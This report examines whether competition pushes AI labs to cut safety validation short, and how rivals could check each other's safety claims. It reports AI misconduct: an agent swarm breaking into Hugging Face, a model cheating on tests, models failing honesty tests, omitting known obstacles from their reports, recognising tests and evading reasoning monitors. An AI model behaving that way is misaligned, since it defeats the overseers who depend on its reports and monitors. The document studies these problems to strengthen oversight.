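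Customers and outside researchers can find jailbreaks within days, so a lab that claimed to have eliminated them would soon look foolish. Honesty can also bring credit, as when METR praised OpenAI for disclosing that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on tests. For claims like these, concern for reputation probably keeps labs honest.

Reputation is a much weaker check on claims about hidden goals or rare disasters. A scheming model could behave well for years. By then, the lab would have replaced it several times and could say that the fault no longer mattered. If the model caused a catastrophe, the lab might have worse problems than lost credibility. A lab could also exaggerate dangers without losing its reputation, because if rivals heed a warning and nobody takes the supposedly dangerous step, nobody finds out whether the warning was true.

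Even errors that surface can be hard to punish fairly. Outsiders often can't tell a careless lab from a careful one that was unlucky, and if they punish every admitted error, labs have more reason to hide them. Rosenstock describes how small deceptions survive for similar reasons. A shopper who buys a 5 kg bag of rice and finds only 2 kg in it will blame the seller and go on trusting other labels, but vaguer terms can change meaning gradually without anyone objecting. "Validated" could shift from meaning replication by a separate team to meaning a quick review by another AI model.

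Signals of good intent also depend on repeated dealings. Rosenstock cites earlier work on cooperation in which players who had let others down could apologise. Apologies helped cooperation develop only when the same players met often enough and some were willing to take the risk of trusting. A lab that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has few future dealings to protect, so concern for its reputation is least likely to keep it honest about that model, for which a false claim could do the most harm.

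## Does competition in fact make labs cut validation short?

A lab that wants to protect its reputation has reason to check its claims, but a close rival gives it reason to hurry. Theory can't settle which reason is stronger in practice. Researchers have observed people playing a race game and measured how racing affects the quality of scientific work. The evidence about the labs themselves is a public record of policies, leaks and delays, much of it written by the labs.

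### A race game with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race over many rounds. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Choosing Unsafe also raised that player's chance of a setback, which took effect only if the player won or tied. The chance grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30% chance of a setback.

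The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so participants could not plan for the last round. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round on, which implies that races averaged nine or ten rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk of a setback was higher, but the 60% and 90% groups hardly differed, and both chose it often. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, and it didn't.

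After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. At those odds, a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

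The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in an analysis that adjusted for the player's first move (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the reduction was about a fifth and could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the effect disappeared and may have reversed. These patterns come from an exploratory search, so they need replication in new data before they deserve much weight.

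Older research on contests often, but not always, supports the same conclusion. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments in which people took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. This resembles the Armstrong model with private capabilities, in which weak teams take more risk. But in the same literature, the effect depends on the rules of the contest and on who is competing.

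Players tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own, which lends some support to the threats that Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreements rely on. If labs behaved the same way, one careless lab could make the rest careless too. To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players follow one of four strategies, two of which respond to the rival's last move. The model reproduces the differences between the groups, but it fits best when players' choices are very noisy and a strategy's success barely affects how many players adopt it. The fit therefore only weakly supports the model's explanation of the results.

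The experiment also can't show how much competition adds to the risk people take, because Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant a rival and varied only the risk. Having some participants develop the technology alone would have shown whether people choose Unsafe less when nobody can overtake them. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a disaster at one lab could hurt everyone. If anything, that gave the players more reason to be careful than a lab has.

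### Rushed work in structural biology

Better evidence that racing lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied these races in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit their structures along with standard measures of their quality. The archive also records when each team collected its data and when it deposited the result, so they could tell how long the team had worked in between.

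The researchers first estimated how important each protein structure would have looked before anyone solved it, based on what scientists already knew about the protein. Structures that looked more important attracted more competing teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality work. Rushing therefore reduced quality most in the structures that other scientists were most likely to build on.

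Important proteins could be harder to study, which would also lower quality. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structures from scientists in large, publicly funded programmes, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. In that group, importance was less strongly linked to speed and poor quality. These scientists would also find difficult proteins harder to study, so the comparison suggests that the race itself causes much of the decline in quality.

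The scientists in this study were professionals doing their normal work with their careers at stake, which makes the study a better guide to labs than a game. They are also the closest real-world match for the researchers in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, who publish less mature work when the threat from rivals grows. They hurried even though the archive would show everyone how good their structures were. A lab's safety claim has no comparable score, so a rushed claim is harder to spot.

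Other differences make the comparison less worrying. A poor structure harms nobody directly and another team can redo it, while a lab that releases a dangerous model may suffer badly itself. The second team to solve a protein also gains little, but a lab that releases its model second can still find customers. Hill and Stein measured the quality of finished work, so their results don't show which checks, if any, the teams cut short.

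### Shorter tests and looser promises

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 said they had six months. Some testers of the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks.

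Both accounts could be true. If a program does in an hour what used to take a tester a week, a shorter test period doesn't mean worse testing. But automation mostly speeds up tests that people have already thought of. Unexpected problems take time to find, and one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

A few days after that report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that matches its safeguards to a model's dangers. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rationale for such a clause is that withholding a capability prevents little harm if a rival already sells it. To make an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it added little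 to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

That last condition would stop two labs from undercutting each other if each could see the other's safeguards accurately. Suppose instead that each lab underestimates the other's safeguards by 20% and sets its own 10% above that estimate. With these invented numbers, both labs' safeguards would fall from 100 to 88, then to 77, then to 68, and each lab would think throughout that it was the more careful one.

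Anthropic has changed its policy more than once. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 promised stronger safeguards for more capable models and said the company would not release a model that was too risky until the safeguards were ready. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that the company also promised to define each AI Safety Level, or ASL, before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, but hadn't published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic gave two explanations, neither of which mentioned rivals. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024, and the company later added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

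Anthropic cited competition when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others race ahead, and that the change renewed Anthropic's commitment to safety. Tech Trenches is critical of the company but accepts his logic.

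Kaplan makes the same argument as the two-lab table at the start, that waiting alone is worse than proceeding. He is probably right that pausing alone hurts the lab that does it, but the pause may still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, one lab's near-complete restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, although its two rivals kept racing. Another argument for dropping the pledge, unrelated to rivals, is that a rule from 2023 could force a company to spend effort on measures that no longer help.

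Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause would therefore depend on the company's own estimate of its lead, and that lead is hard to estimate when leads are short and benchmark scores are uncertain. A lab that wants to continue can also easily conclude that its lead is too small to require a pause.

These policy changes are the most direct evidence that competition affects how labs handle safety, because the companies gave competition as a reason or wrote it into the rules. They don't show that either lab has skipped a check as a result. Labs' warnings have also coincided awkwardly with their business decisions. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies called for a global slowdown in June 2026, and that both released new flagship models and filed to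 go public within the same fortnight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's share filing as a promise to accept outside evaluators but to slow development only if the whole industry did. He also understood the company to be claiming that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI could improve itself. A filing has to warn investors about risks, so it may make the company sound more driven by rivals than it is. A month after the filing, Anthropic announced a delay that no rival had agreed to match.

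### When labs held back

The same two companies have delayed models, sometimes at inconvenient moments.

| Date | Lab | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week | The model might help people make biological weapons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | A break-in by its own agents, and signs of critical cyber capabilities |
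| September 2026 | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | The model didn't meet its safety criteria |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protecting the model from theft and improving alignment |

The first delay is the clearest example of a lab waiting for validation under pressure. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, reports that members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei shortly before the planned release. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released the model. Amodei called the decision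 to delay painful. Because the wait was short and the result was favourable, the episode doesn't show how long Anthropic would have waited if the tests had taken longer.

The two OpenAI delays followed evidence that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. The other reason was the preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

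OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The company now believed that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had first restricted the model 25 days earlier, on preliminary evidence. A lab that waited for confirmation before taking precautions would have left the model under weaker security for those 25 days.

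Later in September OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. In a November document described in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had postponed the model to gain time to meet its safety criteria.

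OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled launch was due. The extra time doesn't seem to have solved the honesty problem. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at getting past the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The card compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the cancelled model.

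### Amodei's argument for slowing down

The November delay came with more explanation than any of the others. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced Amodei that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought every lab should act as if the attack had happened to them, rather than treat it as OpenAI's failure.

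Pacing, as he defines it, is close to waiting for validation. Labs would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he expects an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this benefit, since agents that drop an idea after a few small tests won't use an extra year well by themselves.

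Amodei also wanted no lab to lose its commercial advantage in the slowdown, which requires coordination. By the end of November, Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run without that coordination, although in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* Amodei calls pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he described the delay as a precaution and not a response to any incident. The company would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January.

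Anthropic slowed down in other ways too. It postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met its standards and limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

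Anthropic wants the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, and to improve alignment, so most of that time isn't for validation in the strict sense. The 14-day waiting period is closer to validation, because researchers can use it to examine the new model. Anthropic's decision to restrict one model inside the company while testing continued is also closer, and it is perhaps the most informative example. Labs gain most from hurrying models into internal use, and outsiders wouldn't have noticed if Anthropic had skipped the tests.

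### What the delays cost

Nobody outside the companies knows how much revenue the delays cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission, but he gives no figures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that he puts American labs' lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. By that estimate, a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

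A lab also loses more progress for each week it waits when its research is moving faster. If Anthropic improves its models about 1.9 times as fast as a year ago, as METR estimated, six weeks of lost progress now equals about 11 weeks then. Anthropic won't lose the full six weeks, though, because smaller research projects are continuing.

Under the waiting rule worked out earlier, a lab in the base case could justify waiting 2.8 weeks in a tight race and 9.1 in a loose one. Anthropic's six-week delay would be justified only in the loose race. The company might think it is ahead, expect the extra safety work to reduce the danger by more than the 15 points in the base case, or expect some benefit from the delay that the rule leaves out.

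Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence that the market rewards caution, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and new shares often move sharply for other reasons. Investors may also have read the essay as a sign that Anthropic had enough of a lead to delay, or expected the laws Amodei proposed to bind its rivals too.

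The timing kept the immediate commercial cost low. Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it had new products to sell when it postponed the next training run. Customers would notice the gap only months later, when a successor arrived late. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement for GPT-6.1, and its researchers had worked on other models during the August restrictions. Labs seem more willing to delay when they can keep earning or researching in the meantime, so these delays are a poor guide to what a lab would do if waiting meant having nothing new to sell.

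### Did rivals follow?

Labs have copied each other's policies fairly readily. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, other leading companies released their own versions, according to Obsolete. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts with an employee's access to the company, before the White House accord. Amodei credits the accord with advocating similar steps across the industry.

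By the end of November 2026, they had not done the same with delays. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol 13 days before Anthropic's announcement, and added a version of Sol to ChatGPT a week before it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Exame notes that this was a proposal, not a company commitment, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases.

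Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises Axios's interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their average colleague, but they have seen how their companies make decisions, so their fear is evidence that commercial pressure is a concern inside both labs.

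What happened in 2026 doesn't fit a simple race well. Players in the experiment answered a rival's reckless move with one of their own, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei took it as a reason for every lab, including his own, to slow down. An accident shows how dangerous the technology is, which may make rivals more careful. If a lab quietly skips a check and no accident follows, its rivals get no such warning and may see only that it finished sooner.

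### The case that markets reward safety

If customers, employees or investors prefer careful labs, competition could push labs towards more safety work. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". His main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. His account is first-hand, but he is also describing the strategy behind the company he founded. He admits that a lab has the most influence over others when it leads, but that by leading it speeds up the whole field.

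In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy makes a more formal version of the argument. He models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the company that provides the model can pay for extra safety training. The more training data they collect for this purpose, the fewer accidents they have and the lower their costs.

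The example below uses Tsoy's profit formula for two firms with invented numbers, and ignores the provider's fee. An agency earns 1,000 × q², where

q = (2 − γ − 2c + γc′) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)).

Here c is an agency's cost per sale, including the cost of accidents, c′ is its rival's, and γ measures how similar the two services are. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both costs are 0.40. An agency can cut its cost to 0.35 by spending 12 on safety training. Each cell of the table lists agency A's profit first.

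| | Agency B doesn't invest | Agency B invests |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A doesn't invest | 57.6, 57.6 | 54.4, 59.1 |
| Agency A invests | 59.1, 54.4 | 55.6, 55.6 |

Each agency does better by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest and end up with 55.6 instead of 57.6. This is the same trap as in the two-lab table, except that here the firms do more safety work than is best for their joint profits, because an agency that invests gains partly by taking business from its rival. Tsoy finds that competition between the firms generally has this effect.

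The result is different for the model provider, which corresponds to an AI lab. Suppose it could spend 20 on safety work that would raise the agencies' combined profits by 30. If it can negotiate fees worth only half of that gain, it gets 15 and doesn't do the work. Tsoy concludes that the provider may underinvest in safety for this reason. A legal minimum level of safety would raise investment by both the provider and the agencies, but a strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

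This only partly supports the claim that markets reward safety. The main model has a single provider, so the competition that raises safety is among the lab's customers, not between labs. In the main version, a firm that uses the AI pays for each accident, and accidents affect the provider only through its fees. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and bad advice. It explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers can hardly judge.

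### Little of this concerns AI-generated claims

Most of this evidence is about safety in general. People rather than AI produced the structures that Hill and Stein studied, and the players in the race experiment knew that Unsafe choices were risky. In Tsoy's model, firms know how much their accidents cost. None of these people or firms was acting on a reassuring finding that nobody had checked.

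The delays of 2026 also don't show how a lab would treat a false safety claim produced by AI agents. OpenAI paused because its agents had attacked another company and because its tests suggested that a model was dangerous. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed tests. In each case something had visibly gone wrong. A false safety claim would come with passing scores and a tidy report, so even a lab that reliably stops for bad results would have no obvious reason to pause and could be quick to accept the claim.

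OpenAI defended its shorter testing in 2025 by saying it had automated part of the work, so the time it saved depended on evidence from machines. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to repair evaluation tools under time pressure. Both labs turned to automation when they were short of time, which fits the idea that competition pushes labs to rely on AI-generated evidence. But they might also have automated the work without any rivals, because the tools had become good enough.

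GPT-6.2's tendency to leave out known obstacles is perhaps the most relevant finding, since OpenAI already uses its models for research tasks. If an agent reports that a training method removed deception but doesn't mention that half the test conversations failed to load, its claim will look stronger than it is. OpenAI measured this fault, published it and released the model anyway, so anyone who relies on the model's research now has more to check.

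## What could make a safety claim checkable by a rival?

A lab that trusts a rival's false safety claim may take the same risk and have an accident, and one that trusts a false alarm slows down unnecessarily. A lab would therefore like to check its rivals' claims, but labs are least willing to open their files to competitors. In the autumn of 2026, labs began to let third parties inspect their files instead.

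### Outsiders with an employee's access

Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release and needed permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required testers to submit their work for written approval and keep results from unreleased models confidential. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside a company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which testers can't judge if they see only the model.

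When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic can't block METR's reports and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can describe the cuts publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

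OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | What it examines | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, open-ended | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Cuts in narrow categories |
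| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI must confirm anything employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may assess its monitors again. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work.

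OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She adds that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

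Even so, these evaluators can examine claims that no rival could test. One of the four claims Apollo is examining is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A competitor reading the report will learn whether people with access to the records agreed. It will also learn something about the evidence they didn't get, because Transluce plans to list every access request that OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. A lab's silence is therefore more informative than in the disclosure models, where outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent lab had any evidence to hide.

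The rival still has to trust the evaluator's judgement and independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment, although OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part.

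OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is sensible for a security flaw, but a rival would learn of the flaw only after OpenAI had dealt with it. Transluce does not address internal-only models, which leaves a larger gap because hidden progress made pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

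Embedded evaluators add only a few people to the work of checking. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and Krell points out that banks get teams of them. Money is probably not the only shortage, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Evaluators also take up lab employees' time. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR needed internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

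### Rivals testing each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own internal safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own answered more of them and made more mistakes.

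A lab that runs its own tests on a rival's model sees directly how the model behaves. Because the rival didn't design those tests, it is unlikely to have trained the model to pass them, and they are less likely to share a flaw with the rival's own tests.

The exercise covered released models, so claims about training and internal use still had to be taken on trust. The testers' good faith did too, because a lab can gain customers by finding faults in a competitor's product. Scoring can also be unintentionally unfair. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports Anthropic's warning that AI judges may favour models from their own company. If each lab used its own judge to score the other's model, both could conclude that the rival was less safe.

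Running an existing test on one more model takes little extra work, but reading the results takes time from safety staff who would otherwise be working through their own lab's backlog. Cross-testing therefore uses up checking capacity at both labs unless it replaces work they were going to do anyway.

A neutral tester can make the same comparison without either lab handing its model to a rival. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information about how they used AI agents internally. Each company could then read one evaluator's view of all four, which is closer to what a rival needs than four reviews by different people using different methods. The process had no template and took what METR called "substantial effort" from the companies' staff. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

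### Committing to a prediction before the test

A lab can also make its claim easier to refute by recording, before testing, what the claim predicts and what result would count against it, in a registry the lab can't edit afterwards. The lab with the invented deception finding might register that its retrained model will lie in fewer than 1% of 2,000 new conversations written by another organisation and scored by a named program.

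Registering the method in advance addresses one worry about that finding, that the agents tried forty methods and reported the luckiest. If none of the forty worked and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 87% of the time, compared with 5% for a single method the lab had named in advance. Registration also keeps failures visible, as it did in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment.

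A competitor can verify that the lab predicted the result before announcing it, but not that the lab hadn't already run the test in private, so someone else should write the test conversations after the lab registers its prediction. Registration also doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. A model that recognises tests would fulfil the prediction and might still lie to customers.

If publishing a prediction would reveal a secret, the lab could publish only its hash, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The registry would have to show how many hashes each lab had filed. Otherwise, a lab could file ten conflicting predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

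Labs have taken a step towards making safety claims checkable by rivals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessments aim to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. OpenAI published the four claims in Apollo's pilot before the work was done, so readers will be able to see whether the reports address all four. But it isn't clear from a claim such as "Training did not incentivize subversion" alone what result would refute it.

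Registration adds no checkers, but it costs little and makes each check quicker, because the checker knows what to look for.

### Letting others rerun the work

If a lab releases its data and code, a rival can confirm that the code produces the stated result and test how the result changes under different assumptions. The rival could find a lenient scoring rule that a second team at the original lab, using the same code, would miss. It still has to trust that the lab released all its data, including failed runs, and that the lab tested the same model it uses. The rival also needs the logs to rerun the work, and developers of AI research systems often leave them out.

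Releasing material helps outsiders check a claim only if they have the resources to use it. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that governments pay for computing power in universities so that academics could test companies' claims. This problem came up when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them, OpenAI trained them towards harmful skills. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had rejected and why.

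Rival labs are unusually well placed to rerun each other's work because they have the infrastructure, but they are also the readers a lab least wants to help. Even a lab willing to help them could weaken its tests by publishing them, because later models may learn the questions in training and pass by recognising them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access. A lab could provide such tests by releasing the program that generates the questions and keeping the particular questions it used private.

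### Money at stake

A lab could deposit money that it loses if an independent assessor shows its claim to be false. Suppose skipping validation saves a lab $3 million, and validation would cut the chance that the claim is false from 20% to 5%. If assessors always discover false claims, a deposit of $20 million makes validation worthwhile, because skipping it adds 15 points to the chance of losing the deposit. If they discover one false claim in ten, the deposit has to be $200 million. (These numbers are invented.)

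With a deposit, a competitor sees that the lab would lose money if its claim were wrong, but sees no safety evidence. It has to trust that somebody will find the error and collect. Like the threat to a lab's reputation, a deposit is weakest for claims about hidden goals or rare disasters, and a lab that has caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay.

Lawsuits work similarly, but don't depend on the lab volunteering. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court case can force a company to hand over internal documents, so it may reveal more than the company would have published. But it comes after the harm, and fear of being sued could make staff reluctant to write down their doubts.

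Paying people who find flaws in safety claims could lead to more checking. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers pilot such bounties for safety problems. But AI agents would make it easy to submit thousands of doubtful reports, which someone at the lab would have to read.

### What a 5% audit finds

Suppose a lab's agents have produced 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and an auditor who can't check them all checks a random 50. Each claim in the sample has a 98% chance of being true, so the chance that the auditor finds no false claims is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

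That may be tolerable if the false claims concern minor details. But suppose the safety case rests on only 50 of the 1,000 claims, and five of those 50 are false. A random sample of 50 will contain two or three of these important claims, and 77% of the time it will miss all five false ones. An auditor who spent the same effort checking the 50 important claims would find all five. A random sample would need about 450 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

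Deciding which claims are important takes judgement, but an imperfect list still helps a lot. If the auditor's list has a 60% chance of including any given important claim, the list leaves out all five false ones only 1% of the time. If just one important claim is false, the list leaves it out 40% of the time, compared with 95% for a random sample.

A lab that knew the list could take less care with claims that weren't on it, so an auditor should spend part of its effort checking claims chosen at random. The auditor also has to control the selection, because a lab that could withhold 20 claims of its choice from the 1,000 could guarantee a clean result. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons such as security or intellectual property, though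 it agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

### Trade secrets

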